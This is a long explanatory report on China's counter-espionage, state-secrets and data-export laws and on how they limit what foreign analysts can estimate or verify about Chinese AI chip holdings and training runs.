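# China's counter-espionage, data-security and state-secrets laws and what outsiders can verify about Chinese AI computing power

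## Chinese AI computing power and how outsiders learn about it

Compute is the computing power available for training and running AI models. Analysts measure it in operations per second or in numbers of chips. Most of it comes from AI chips, which perform huge numbers of simple calculations at the same time. The best-known designer of these chips is the American company Nvidia. The largest supplier in China is Huawei, which sells its chips under the name Ascend.

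Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China, and nobody can judge whether that policy works without some idea of how many chips Chinese organisations have obtained anyway. Any future international agreement to limit AI development would need the same information. No public list shows who in China holds which chips, so foreign analysts make estimates from company accounts, purchase notices, court papers and satellite images. Since 2021 a series of Chinese laws and police actions has made some of that material harder or riskier to obtain.

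### Chips, clusters and training runs

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. Chips process a very large body of text and adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. This is far too much work for one chip, so developers spread it over thousands. A cluster is a large group of AI chips on one site that can work on one task. The research organisation Epoch AI keeps a public dataset of clusters, and its *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025) limits the term to chips on a continuous campus. A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the most common kind of AI chip. Running the finished model to answer users, which engineers call inference, also takes chips.

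AI chips differ so much in computing power that a simple count is misleading, so analysts convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same total computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's peak rate, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

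Converting chip counts to H100-equivalents can also shrink them dramatically. Chinese customers bought roughly 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a 2026 estimate from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, converts these to about 224,000 H100-equivalents. But this measure is based on specifications, and a chip's actual performance depends on the task. ChinaTalk cautions that the H20 has so much memory bandwidth that it arguably serves users better than an H100 does. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, calculated that four of Huawei's Ascend 950 chips roughly match one Nvidia GB300 for inference, while in training the GB300 delivers eight to ten times as much.

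### Holding chips and using them

How many chips an organisation holds is one question, and what it did with them is another. News coverage often runs the two together.

An Lin, a research director at Alibaba Cloud, has said that some Chinese companies own 10,000 chips but have scattered them over several data centres, with a few hundred or a few thousand in each. An calls this a "fake" 10,000-chip cluster, according to a translation by ChinaTalk. In a "pseudo" cluster, the chips are in one building but work on separate models. An considers a cluster true only if all 10,000 chips can train a single model together. Many chips also stood idle. The Chinese outlet TMTPost estimated that customers used 560 million of the 1.7 billion chip-hours that the country's AI computing centres supplied in the first half of 2024, or about a third.

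A company can also use chips that it does not own. About a million of the 2.8 million H100-equivalents in ChinaTalk's estimate are outside China, and Chinese companies use them over the internet. A chip's location is therefore a poor guide to who uses it, as *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes about its own finding that China hosts 15% of the recorded performance of AI clusters. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* distinguishes the compute that developers use from the compute that they own.

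The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 chips. *DeepSeek Debates*, by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Nvidia chips of the same generation. Both figures can be true, though many readers took the second as a refutation of the first. A company with 50,000 chips can train one model on about 4% of them.

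### Verification and estimation

An estimate is a likely value, with a margin of error, worked out from indirect evidence. Verification is stricter and means confirming a claim with evidence that the claimant does not control. ChinaTalk's total is an estimate, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, and its author calls the true number "unknowable for any tight ranges".

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives enough detail for anyone to check the arithmetic behind DeepSeek's claim that it trained the model on 2,048 chips in "less than two months". The chips were H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia designed with slower links between chips to comply with the US export rules of the time. The main training stage took 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and used 14.8 trillion tokens, which makes 2.664 million chip-hours. Spread across 2,048 chips,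 that is about 1,300 hours, or 54 days, which is consistent with the claim. Two smaller stages bring the total to 2.788 million chip-hours, which would cost $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour.

The figures agree with one another, but they all come from DeepSeek. Outsiders can also estimate how much computation a model of this size should need. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) does this with general formulas and arrives at 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations, or about 2.5 million chip-hours, some 10% below DeepSeek's figure. This makes the claim plausible but does not confirm it, because the formulas estimate the amount of work, not which machines did it. DeepSeek could have done the same work with 4,096 chips in half the time, or with fewer, more powerful chips that US rules barred it from buying.

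An outsider would need records from the training run itself to confirm the claim. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) lists suitable records, including the chip type, the start and end times and a checksum of the training logs, and proposes that developers sign them cryptographically and tie them to the exact model file. A signature exposes later tampering, but a developer can also sign a false record, so the outsider would want to repeat some of the training. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, tested a scheme in which the trainer supplies quick "fingerprints" of the model's behaviour and the verifier occasionally demands a replay of part of the training. They tried it on models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters, far smaller than DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion.

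Even a perfect replay would not show what the company's other chips were doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a way to check this, called compute accounting. An inspector adds up the chip use that a data centre has declared and shown to be genuine, then compares the total with the chips' maximum capacity. If the difference is small, the chips did not have enough spare capacity for a hidden training run. All these methods need the company to open its records or machines, and a company in China can do so only as far as Chinese law allows.

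Accusations about Chinese AI computing power need as much proof as boasts about it. In February 2026 a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its newest model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, a possible breach of US export controls (*China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, 2026). The official declined to say how the government got this information, so outsiders could not check the claim, though the government may well have had proof.

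### Where the evidence comes from

Most foreign work on Chinese compute is open-source research, which uses information that anyone may lawfully obtain. The table lists the main sources, plus interviews. The last column matters most because Chinese police and regulators can act directly only on people and servers inside the country.

| Source | What it reveals | Does it depend on people or servers inside China? |
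|---|---|---|
| Company registers | Who owns and runs a company, and which firms belong together | Yes |
| Tenders | What a public body wants to buy, sometimes down to the chip model and quantity | Yes |
| Stock-exchange filings | Sales, spending and sometimes chip shipments | Partly: Nvidia files in the United States, many Chinese firms at home |
| Technical papers | The chips, hours and methods that a developer chooses to disclose | Partly: the papers circulate worldwide, but the researchers work in China |
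| Chip teardowns | How, and often by whom, a chip was made | No, once a sample is abroad |
| Interviews | Plans, shortages and actual use | Yes, if the speaker or a colleague lives in China |
| Court cases | Smuggling routes and quantities, as prosecutors allege them | No, for cases in foreign courts |
| Customs records | Shipments of chips and servers between countries | Partly: trading partners keep their own records |
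| Satellite images | Buildings, cooling equipment and dates of construction | No |

Each source answers only part of the question. Nvidia's accounts show $6.16 billion of revenue from China in the first half of 2024, but not which organisations received the chips. Tenders do identify the buyer. For example, two purchase documents from the state-owned operator China Mobile sought more than 9,200 Ascend servers, or roughly 36,000 to 74,000 chips at four to eight per server. Technical papers can reveal more than they state outright. When the Chinese delivery company Meituan announced that it had trained a model on more than 50,000 domestic chips, it mentioned that each had less memory than an H800. This allowed Cunningham to rule out Huawei's newer chips and suggest the older 910B or something similar, but he said Meituan's claim of a smooth run "cannot be independently verified".

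Analysts usually combine sources. *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), by the Washington research group C4ADS, pairs tender notices with corporate records to trace who supplied restricted Nvidia chips. Epoch AI relies mainly on public indictments and journalism for information on chips smuggled into China from other countries. Its *AI chips* uses customs records from around the world and data on domestic production to estimate that about 10% of all AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China.

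Satellite images come closest to verification, because a building's owner does not control the camera. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* calls them a layer of independent verification. But they show a building, not the computation inside it, and analysts still use Chinese sources to interpret them. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), for example, combines images with a local government notice to determine when one Huawei building in Inner Mongolia opened.

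Smuggling would leave gaps in this evidence even if China had no secrecy laws, because a company caught with smuggled chips could lose its supplier. In *China's spies set sights on AI semiconductors years before Nvidia scandal*, a *New York Times* report of November 2026, Buckley and Barnes cite anonymous foreign officials who say that the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence and counter-intelligence agency, has a team that helps companies acquire and smuggle advanced chips. If they are right, the ministry, which enforces the Counter-Espionage Law, also has an interest in keeping chip holdings secret.

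### "Silicon Twist"

The best-known open-source study of Chinese chips is *Silicon Twist*, published in June 2022 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington. *Silicon Twist* draws on 66,000 purchase records that Chinese military units and state-owned defence companies published in 2020, and identifies 24 contracts for a total of 97 AI chips. American companies had designed nearly all of these chips, and the researchers found no order for a high-end chip of Chinese design. The seven vendors were intermediaries, none of them on a US blacklist, and probably none of the sales would have needed an export licence.

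CSET found only 97 chips. That was enough to prove that the Chinese military bought American AI chips through middlemen, but not to show how many it had, because the researchers saw only what the buyers had chosen to publish. CSET called the result "a limited but detailed look". It recommended that Washington control chips based on their technical features instead of who buys them, and collect more open-source information.

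In May 2023 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the study was among several that had alarmed senior Chinese officials, some of whom complained that Washington think tanks were mining public Chinese data to justify a hard line on technology sales. *China's Data Crackdown + ChatGPT Crime* (Schneider and Zhang, 2023) quotes the report at length. According to the newspaper's sources, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, had told data providers in March to restrict overseas access to several kinds of records, including procurement documents. The sources were anonymous, and China had begun reviewing data exports months earlier, so the study could have been at most one cause of the restrictions.

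Procurement notices also remained available. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), by CSET researchers, draws on thousands of military requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024. Costello (2026), of the data company WireScreen, analysed more than 3,800 military and government procurement records and traced a network of 374 companies. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick, cites a military laboratory's request for sixteen H100s in May 2025, long after the United States had banned their sale to China. McFaul and Bresnick say their documents still cannot show the scale of the military's use of American chips, and a request does not prove that the chips were delivered.

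### The measures since 2021

The March 2023 order was one step in a longer series. Since 2020, the Commerce Ministry has had rules for an unreliable entity list, which names foreign organisations that people and firms in China may be forbidden to deal with. The main later steps are these.

- September 2021: the Data Security Law takes effect.
- September 2022: the Cyberspace Administration begins to review major exports of data, the start of the closure in The China Project's *Cut off from China’s data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty*.
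- March 2023: officials detain five employees of Mintz Group, an American firm that does due diligence (checking a company's owners, finances and conduct before a client deals with it).
- April 2023: foreign users lose access to Chinese academic and company databases, and officials question staff of the consultancy Bain in Shanghai.
- July 2023: a broader Counter-Espionage Law takes effect.
- 2024: China revises its law on state secrets, information that it classifies because disclosure would harm national security or interests. Detailed rules follow in September, as Chen, in *China details expanded law on state secrets, eyeing data security*, reported for Reuters.
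- 2025: the State Council, China's cabinet, issues detailed rules for the 2021 law against foreign sanctions.
- Spring 2026: two further decrees, Nos. 834 and 835, cover supply-chain security and foreign laws that reach into China, as Jones Day's *Caught In The Crossfire* (2026) explains. The first also touches on gathering supply-chain information, though in the reading of Steptoe's *Two Regulations, One Direction* it does not ban due diligence as such.
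- June 2026: new trade-secret rules cover data and algorithms, according to NDTV Profit's *China Adds Data and AI to Trade Secret Rules to Block Leaks*.
- August 2026: organisations that process "important data", whose leak could harm national security or the public interest, must assess their risks every year and report to the authorities, under measures that The National Law Review's *China Newsletter* (2026) summarises.
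- October 2026: exporters of technology in 40 fields, 23 of them in AI, must register first, and the Commerce Ministry drafts penalties for foreigners who infringe Chinese trade secrets. The National Law Review's *China’s Ministry of Commerce Releases Draft Provisions Targeting Foreign Entities* (2026) covers both.

How much have these measures reduced foreign analysts' ability to verify how many AI chips Chinese organisations hold and what they train with them? How much of this information would be hidden anyway?

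## What the counter-espionage and state-secrets laws forbid

China's Counter-Espionage Law and Law on Guarding State Secrets do not mention AI chips. Whether a foreigner may learn how many chips a cluster holds depends on broader terms, such as "national security", "intelligence" and "secrets concerning science and technology". Chinese officials and courts decide what these terms cover and do not publish all their criteria.

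### What counts as espionage

China adopted the Counter-Espionage Law in 2014 and revised it in April 2023, effective 1 July that year. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2023) compared the old and new definitions of espionage. China Daily's *Counterespionage Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2023) contains the official English translation of the revised law.

| | 2014 law | 2023 law (Article 4) |
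|---|---|---|
| Information that people may not steal, spy out, buy or illegally provide | "State secrets or intelligence" | The same, plus "any other document, data, material or article related to national security or interests" |
| Hacking | No separate clause | Attacks on state bodies, organisations that handle secrets and key information infrastructure |
| Offering one's services to a spy agency | Not listed | Listed |
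| Spying on a third country from China | Not listed | Covered if it endangers China's security |

The longer list of protected information matters most to researchers, because people can break this rule without any link to a spy agency. It applies to any overseas institution or individual, anyone they instigate or fund, and any Chinese person or company that colludes with them. The State Council's detailed rules for the earlier version of the law, *中华人民共和国反间谍法实施细则* (2017), count foreigners living in China as "overseas individuals". They also count the Chinese branches of foreign bodies as "overseas organisations", which covers the Beijing office of a foreign think tank.

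The law defines the acts that count as espionage more narrowly than the information it protects. Reading and analysing are not listed, but "spying out" is, and the law does not define it. The official translation also refers to "illegally purchasing or providing" information, while in the Chinese text "illegally" applies only to "provide". A purchase might therefore count as espionage even if it broke no other rule.

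### What investigators may do

Officers of the Ministry of State Security and its local branches have these main powers.

- **Devices:** With the approval of a city-level chief, officers may examine the electronic equipment and software of "relevant" people and organisations, a word that can cover more than suspects.
- **Records:** With the same approval, they may read and take documents and data. The holder must cooperate, although officers may take only what the task requires.
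- **Questioning:** They may summon a person for eight hours, or 24 in complex cases. People with relevant information must provide it truthfully and may not refuse.
- **Property:** They may search people and premises, look into suspects' finances, and seize or freeze property.
- **Travel:** They may stop any suspect, Chinese or foreign, from leaving the country. The ministry may also keep a Chinese citizen in China who is not a suspect, if it thinks that person could harm national security once abroad, and it may refuse entry to foreigners.

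These powers weaken any promise of confidentiality a researcher makes to a source. Officers can find the conversation on either person's phone, and colleagues who know about it must answer questions.

According to the China Daily text of Article 54, an individual whose espionage does not amount to a crime can face a warning, up to 15 days in detention and a fine of up to 50,000 yuan (about $7,200). The maximum fine for an organisation is 500,000 yuan. If the offender's illegal gains reach these sums, the fine becomes one to five times the gains, which could be serious for a consultancy that sells reports. The ministry can also advise regulators to close a business or revoke its licence. Anyone who knowingly supports the espionage faces the same penalties.

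Most people can challenge a penalty through an administrative review and then in court, but the ministry's decision to expel a foreigner is final. A deported foreigner is banned from returning for ten years.

### How much the 2023 revision changed

Critics called the new wording open-ended. The US government's counter-intelligence centre warned companies that China had widened what counts as espionage to include anything related to national security "without defining terms", according to Vumetric's *US authorities warn on China's new counter-espionage law* (2023). The law firm Hogan Lovells made the same point in *China amends the Anti-Espionage Law* (2023) and added that security officials would have more discretion to investigate. Cohen, in *New Regulations on Discipline from CCP's Central Commission for Discipline Inspection*, wrote that the planned amendments would add to the law's "already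 breathtaking breadth".

A&O Shearman argues in *The revised PRC Counter-Espionage law* (2023) that Chinese courts could punish people for passing on unmarked material long before the revision. Article 111 of the Criminal Law makes it a crime to steal, spy out, buy or illegally supply state secrets or intelligence for foreigners. The Supreme People's Court issued an interpretation of that article in 2001, and CECC, a US government commission on China, published a partial translation, *Interpretations of Certain Issues Regarding the Specific Laws to be Used*. Under the interpretation, "intelligence" means matters that involve the nation's security and interests and are not public or, under relevant regulations, should not be. The interpretation also covers an item "not marked secret" if the person who passes it to a foreigner knows, or should know, that it relates to the nation's security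 and interests.

Jeremy Daum, a specialist in Chinese law at Yale, similarly said in The China Project's *Should you be frightened by China’s revision to the anti-espionage law?* (2023) that security forces "already had an enormous amount of discretion" and that the revision "doubled down on that". Daum thinks that such uncertainty runs counter to the rule of law, but dates the problem to well before 2023.

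On criminal liability, Daum and A&O Shearman have the better argument. The court's test for unmarked items is almost the same as the wording lawmakers added in 2023. The dates also support that argument, since officials detained the Mintz employees in March 2023 and questioned Bain's staff in April, before the revision took effect, and so were not using the new definition.

The revision made more difference for conduct short of a crime. A&O Shearman lists express penalties for companies, including fines and the loss of business licences, among the significant changes. It also notes that the law sets no standard of intent for these penalties. A court applying the 2001 interpretation must ask whether the accused knew, or should have known, that the material was sensitive, but the law does not require this of a security officer imposing a fine.

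Under Article 38, if a case may involve a crime, the state-secrets authorities assess whether the material is a state secret or intelligence. The article does not provide for this assessment of "other" documents and data, or in cases that end in a fine.

The Chinese government presents the law as a defence against a real and growing threat. The law requires officers to respect human rights, bars them from exceeding their powers and lets people report abuses. A&O Shearman gives these limits some weight and finds the new law "in some respects, less opaque" than the old one. Officials have also defended individual cases. After a Japanese executive of the drug company Astellas was arrested in March 2023, China's ambassador to Tokyo said it was becoming "more and more certain" that this was a spy case.

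### Who decides that something is a state secret

The Law on Guarding State Secrets dates from 1988 and was revised in 2010 and again in February 2024. This latest revision took effect in May 2024. Lawmakers approved it after two readings, although most laws go through three (Ross, *China Revised the State Secrets Law*, 2024). It was still current in March 2026, when JETRO, Japan's trade promotion agency, updated its translation, *中華人民共和国国家秘密保護法* (2026).

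A matter becomes a state secret only when officials classify it through a legal procedure, which also limits who may know it and for how long. The partial English translation in LexisNexis' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024) lists the fields in which secrets can exist, including defence and diplomacy as well as "national economic and social development" and "science and technology". The list does not show which information in those fields is secret.

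The working criteria are in more detailed catalogues. The national state-secrets administration draws these up, alone or with other central bodies, and the Central Military Commission does so for military matters. The full Chinese text of the law, Xinhua's *中华人民共和国保守国家秘密法* (2024), requires the catalogues to be published only "within the relevant scope", meaning among the people who need them. Outsiders therefore cannot reliably look up whether the size of a government AI cluster is secret. NPC Observer's *Law on Guarding State Secrets* (2024), which compares the old and new texts, shows that the 2010 law had the same rule, so this obstacle predates the recent tightening.

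The head of each state body, or someone the head appoints, makes its classification decisions. Central and provincial bodies can use all three secrecy levels, and city-level bodies can use the lower two. Other organisations need written delegation. The National Administration of State Secrets Protection's 2014 classification rules (*国家秘密定密管理暂行规定*) allowed agencies to delegate the power to organisations that carried out classified research or production for them.

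A private AI company therefore cannot make its chip count a state secret just by deciding to. But if it builds a cluster for the army, it may have to protect the project's details at the secrecy level the army has chosen.

The State Council's 2024 regulations implementing the law, *中华人民共和国保守国家秘密法实施条例*, also cover matters that seem to meet the law's definition of a state secret but are not in the catalogues. The state body must choose a provisional secrecy level and protect the information at once. It then has ten working days to report to the state-secrets authorities, who have another ten to decide. A state body could therefore make a cluster's size secret, at least for a few weeks, before anyone outside it had considered the matter.

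Two provisions affect open-source research. State bodies must check each item for secrets before they publish it, under a principle of "review first, publish later". They must also protect data that are harmless individually but become a state secret when combined. NPC Observer's comparison shows no equivalent of this second duty in the 2010 law. Both duties apply to the bodies that hold the information, not to its readers, but they give officials a reason to withhold purchase notices that would once have gone online.

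The rules also limit secrecy by barring state bodies from classifying matters that the law requires them to disclose and by requiring them to review their secrets every year. A legislative official said the revision put into law measures that had proved effective since 2012 (Xinhua, *China adopts revised Law on Guarding State Secrets*, 2024). When the implementing regulations followed, officials pointed to the spread of digital technology (Cao, *New regulations to help protect State secrets*, 2024).

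### Work secrets

The 2024 revision also brought "work secrets" into the law. These are matters, other than state secrets, that a state body or another organisation handling state secrets produces or obtains in its work, and whose disclosure would have "certain adverse effects". The October 2023 draft was more specific, referring to harm to national security, the public interest or the body's ability to do its job. The final version leaves the details to separate rules, and the implementing regulations require central government bodies to define the work secrets in their own fields.

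Winston & Strawn's *China and Hong Kong Expand Protections Over State Secrets* describes most of the revision as modernisation, but notes that work secrets have no clear definition. Geopolitechs' *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* expresses less concern. It interprets the rules as applying mainly to government bodies, and notes that the Civil Servant Law of 2005 already required officials to keep work secrets.

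The text supports the second reading on punishment. For serious leaks of work secrets, the implementing regulations provide for disciplinary action against the responsible staff and set no penalty for a foreigner who receives the information. But many Chinese computing centres belong to local governments, and the rules on work secrets now give officials there another reason not to tell a visitor how busy the chips are, even when that information is not a state secret.

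### How state secrets can lawfully reach foreigners

Chinese law has long allowed state bodies to share secrets with foreigners under official control. Article 30 of the 2010 law required the approval of a central or provincial government department and a confidentiality agreement with the recipient. Article 37 of the 2024 law, which replaced it, requires a body to follow "relevant state rules" when it supplies state secrets to foreign parties or to organisations they have set up in China, or when it employs a foreigner who needs to know a secret.

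Article 44 of the implementing regulations requires the body to review and assess the disclosure, sign a confidentiality agreement and make sure that the recipient keeps to it. The 2010 law named the authority that approves a disclosure, but neither article does, and the secrecy rules they refer to may not all be public.

Nobody may post or ship secret material abroad, and carrying it across the border requires official approval. The regulations forbid carrying top-secret material across the border at all, unless other state rules allow it. If an international agreement ever provided for foreign inspectors of a classified cluster, they could therefore find it easier to read records on site than to take copies home.

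Only the bodies that hold the secrets can use this route. An employee who thinks foreigners ought to see a document has no equivalent procedure.

### A researcher asks an engineer for a chip count

When a foreign researcher asks an engineer at a Chinese company how many chips its newest cluster holds, the risk is small if the company has already announced the number, as Meituan did when it presented its model. But the size of a military laboratory's cluster may well be a state secret, and someone could be detained for up to ten days just for possessing a document that contains it.

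Most cases lie in between. An unpublished figure from a commercial company is not a state secret unless an authorized body has classified it, but it might still "relate to national security or interests". The engineer could argue that the cluster only trains a shopping assistant. Investigators could reply that AI chips are a strategic technology under foreign sanctions, and that anyone in the industry should know this. Neither the law nor the 2001 interpretation settles the matter.

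The engineer has much more to lose than the researcher. Someone who lives in China can face detention, a fine, an exit ban or, in a serious case, prosecution. A researcher who visits China faces many of the same risks and can also be expelled, but one who calls from London mainly risks trouble on a later trip. Hong Kong Free Press (2023) reported that Daum expected the revised law to have a "chilling effect on Chinese citizens who have contact with foreigners".

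Such contact was already dangerous under the old law. In February 2022 officials detained Dong Yuyu, a senior editor at the state newspaper *Guangming Daily*, during a hotel lunch with a Japanese diplomat. Dong's family told reporters that such meetings were a normal part of the job.

An engineer may refuse to answer for reasons other than the espionage law. Employers commonly treat chip numbers as trade secrets, and some may be hiding smuggled chips. A refusal alone is therefore not evidence that the law has had an effect.

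### An analyst abroad reads a public tender

The safest of the three cases is that of an analyst in Washington who downloads a notice in which a Chinese university asks for bids to supply AI servers. The analyst has not stolen or bought anything, and the university published the notice on purpose. Under the secrets law, even a state secret is declassified when the state body keeping it decides to publish it and formally does so.

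Some risk remains. If the university published the notice by mistake, the information could still be "intelligence", because the court's definition includes matters that should not have become public. If the analyst got the notice through a commercial data provider with staff and servers in China, officials could accuse the provider of illegally supplying the data. A Chinese official could also see a secret in a large collection of purchase records, like the one behind *Silicon Twist*, even if no single record contains it.

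The Ministry of State Security has made clear that this kind of research worries it. In a May 2026 notice reported by Global Times, the ministry warned that foreign spy agencies were targeting industries including semiconductors, high-end chips and AI. It listed "open-source scraping", the automated collection of public information, among their methods, along with phishing and purchases on the dark web.

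Phishing is a crime almost everywhere, but think tanks routinely collect published tenders, and the notice does not make that illegal. Most of its criticism is aimed at Chinese organisations that handle secrets carelessly, and it is likely to affect what they publish.

Article 4 does not limit espionage to acts inside China. The ministry can refuse entry to an analyst from Washington, and it can act against one who does travel to China. Publishing the results adds some risk. The Government of Canada's *China’s intelligence law and the country’s future intelligence competitions* notes that the 2017 rules treat publishing information that endangers state security as an offence related to espionage, particularly if the author has ties to an intelligence agency or an organisation that China considers hostile. An analyst with relatives or colleagues in China has more reason to worry.

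### An employee reports an undeclared training run

In the last case, a Chinese company has promised to declare its large training runs, and an employee tells a foreign organisation that the company has hidden one. This is the most dangerous of the three cases because the employee provides unpublished information to an overseas organisation, intends it to reach foreign governments, and would find it hard to claim not to know it was important. If the run was part of a classified project, the report would also disclose a state secret.

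The Counter-Espionage Law protects people who help the security services, report espionage or complain about abuses by security officers. It contains no exception for someone who informs a foreign body in the public interest. The employee could not use the approval route in the secrets law either, since only the organisation that holds the secret can use it. An international agreement that relied on whistleblowers would therefore need China to change its law or create a lawful channel. Reporting to a Chinese regulator would avoid the charge of supplying foreigners, but outsiders would learn nothing unless the regulator passed the report on.

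Employees in classified posts need permission to travel abroad, and after they leave the job the authorities restrict their travel and new employment for a period.

### How often the risk becomes a case

The texts establish who can be punished, for what conduct and with what maximum penalties, but contain little information about how often penalties are imposed. Daum said in 2023 that "the extent of enforcement is still unclear, and that's part of the problem". He added that the authorities generally handle national-security cases with more secrecy than others. A warning or a short detention can leave no public trace. The ministry's 2026 notice refers to cases from recent years, but Global Times's report on it does not give the number of cases.

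Available figures rarely separate cases by law. The rights group Safeguard Defenders estimated in 2023 that at least tens of thousands of people in China were under exit bans at any one time. It also counted at least 15 laws that allow such bans, so its estimate doesn't show how many bans involved suspected espionage, let alone questions about computer chips.

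## Rules on exporting data and answering foreign inquiries

The espionage and secrecy laws apply to anyone who handles protected information, and a separate set of rules applies to the company that holds it. A Chinese cloud provider's chip inventory is usually not a state secret, but the provider may still need official permission to send the list abroad or show it to a foreign official. Whether it needs permission depends on who is asking and whether a Chinese regulator has put the information in a protected category.

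### Important data and core data

The Data Security Law, which took effect in September 2021, defines data as any record of information, electronic or not, so it covers a spreadsheet listing chips. DigiChina's English translation, *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), notes that the law's territory is generally thought to exclude Hong Kong and Macao. Emailing the spreadsheet from Shenzhen to a fund in Hong Kong would therefore count as an export.

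Under Article 21, regulators grade data by its importance to the economy and society, and by the harm that altering, destroying, leaking or misusing it would cause. The grade that matters most for chip counts is "important data", but the law does not list what belongs in it. A national coordinating body oversees the catalogues of important data, and each region and government department works out the details for its own field. "Core data" is a higher grade with stricter rules, for data that bears on national security, the "lifelines" of the economy, people's livelihoods or major public interests.

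Most business information falls into neither grade, and a company can generally send it abroad without approval, though personal data has separate rules. Regulators can fine a company 100,000 to 1 million yuan (about $14,000 to $140,000) for exporting important data without clearance. In serious cases, they can fine it up to 10 million yuan and close the business. The higher fine appears in the Chinese text of Article 46 but not in the English one.

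Two other provisions of the Data Security Law affect research on Chinese companies. Data brokers must ask sellers where their data came from, check the identity of both parties and keep records, so a Chinese broker has to know who its foreign customers are. Article 41 requires public bodies to publish government data promptly and accurately unless another law exempts it, so a city government that stops publishing tenders for its computing centre cannot cite the Data Security Law alone as the reason.

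### Requests from foreign courts and officials

Article 36 of the Data Security Law forbids organisations and individuals in China from giving data stored in mainland China to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without the Chinese authorities' approval. The rule covers every grade of data, so a company would need approval to give a foreign prosecutor even trivial records.

The article does not name the approving authority, set a deadline for its decision, or define "law enforcement". The Chinese term, 执法, commonly refers to the work of administrative regulators as well as police, so it very probably covers the office of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls. A company that answers such an office without approval risks a fine of up to 1 million yuan, or up to 5 million yuan and possible closure if the consequences are serious. The managers responsible also face fines.

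Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025), a guide for lawyers, classifies Article 36 as a blocking statute, a law that stops people from complying with foreign legal demands. According to the guide, China's limits on collecting and exporting data also apply to a company's internal investigations. A foreign server maker that suspects its Chinese subsidiary of diverting chips may therefore have trouble exporting the subsidiary's records, even if no foreign official is involved yet.

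Article 36 covers only data stored in mainland China, but Chinese companies also use many AI chips abroad. If a Chinese company keeps the records of its Malaysian cluster on a server in Malaysia, Article 36, as worded, does not cover them. The company may still refuse to hand them over, because a separate clause of the law allows China to pursue conduct abroad that harms its national security.

### The export security assessment

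Investors, customers and researchers are not law-enforcement bodies, so Article 36 does not apply to them. Their main obstacle is the export security assessment, a Cyberspace Administration review required under the agency's rules since 1 September 2022.

1. The company decides whether it needs a review. Important data always does. Personal data does when it concerns more than a set number of people.
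2. The company assesses its own export, including whether the transfer is necessary, how sensitive the data is and whether the recipient can protect it.
3. It submits this assessment and its contract with the recipient to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration, which has five working days to check that the papers are complete.
4. The national office has seven working days to decide whether to accept the application.
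5. The national office then has 45 working days to reach a decision, and can extend this for complicated cases. It consults other departments, and it also considers the law and security conditions in the recipient's country.
6. A company that disagrees with the result can ask for a second assessment within 15 working days. The second result is final.

If every stage takes its full time, a company waits 57 working days, more than eleven weeks. The contract is a bigger difficulty for open-source research because the procedure is designed for a known recipient who agrees to protect the data. That suits a foreign parent company or a customer, but not a think tank that wants to publish what it receives.

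Companies that run critical information infrastructure, such as major telecoms networks, must also follow the Cybersecurity Law. China amended that law in October 2025, and CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026) translates the new version.

### How China relaxed the rules

Companies complained that they could not tell what counted as important data, and in March 2024 the Cyberspace Administration eased the rules. A company no longer has to submit data for assessment as important data unless a regulator has told it the data is important or has published a list that includes it. The new rules also exempted data produced in trade, academic cooperation, manufacturing and marketing, provided it contained no personal or important data. Approvals now last three years instead of two.

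The first change matters most for chip counts. A company can send its chip inventory to a private recipient abroad without an assessment if it has received no notice and no published list includes anything like that inventory.

The 2024 rules also let free-trade zones write "negative lists" of data that needs a review or another formality before it leaves China. Other data in the same industry can leave freely. Huld, in *The “Negative Lists” Easing Data Export in China’s FTZs*, describes the zones as test sites for more flexible rules and reports a proposal for one national list. Beijing published its first list on 30 August 2024, and the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Releases First Scenario-Based Negative List for Data Cross-Border Flows* (2024) calls it the first built around specific business situations. Shanghai's 2025 list covers companies throughout the city, except operators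 of critical infrastructure.

To use Beijing's list, a company files a form and a written promise with its district, which has ten working days to give a first opinion. City agencies then confirm or change that opinion. According to Beijing's rules for using the list, these agencies include the city's state security bureau, which also helps to interpret the rules. An accepted filing is valid for three years, and officials can compare what the company declared with what it sent. Industries without a list follow the national rules, and core data is excluded.

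### Whether AI data or computing capacity counts

The city of Beijing treats some AI data as important. The second edition of its *数据出境管理清单* (2025) has a chapter on AI training data and another on trade logistics that covers some customs records of AI companies. The city's rules for using the list come with a data classification guide that gives further examples.

| Document and field | What Beijing treats as important data | What this could cover in AI computing |
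|---|---|---|
| Export list: AI training data | Valuable and sensitive research data that affects the industry's competitiveness, such as source code, key component data and foundation-model data | The code and model files needed to repeat a training run |
| Export list: AI training data | Text, sound and images that could harm national security, the economy or public health if leaked or misused | Some training datasets |
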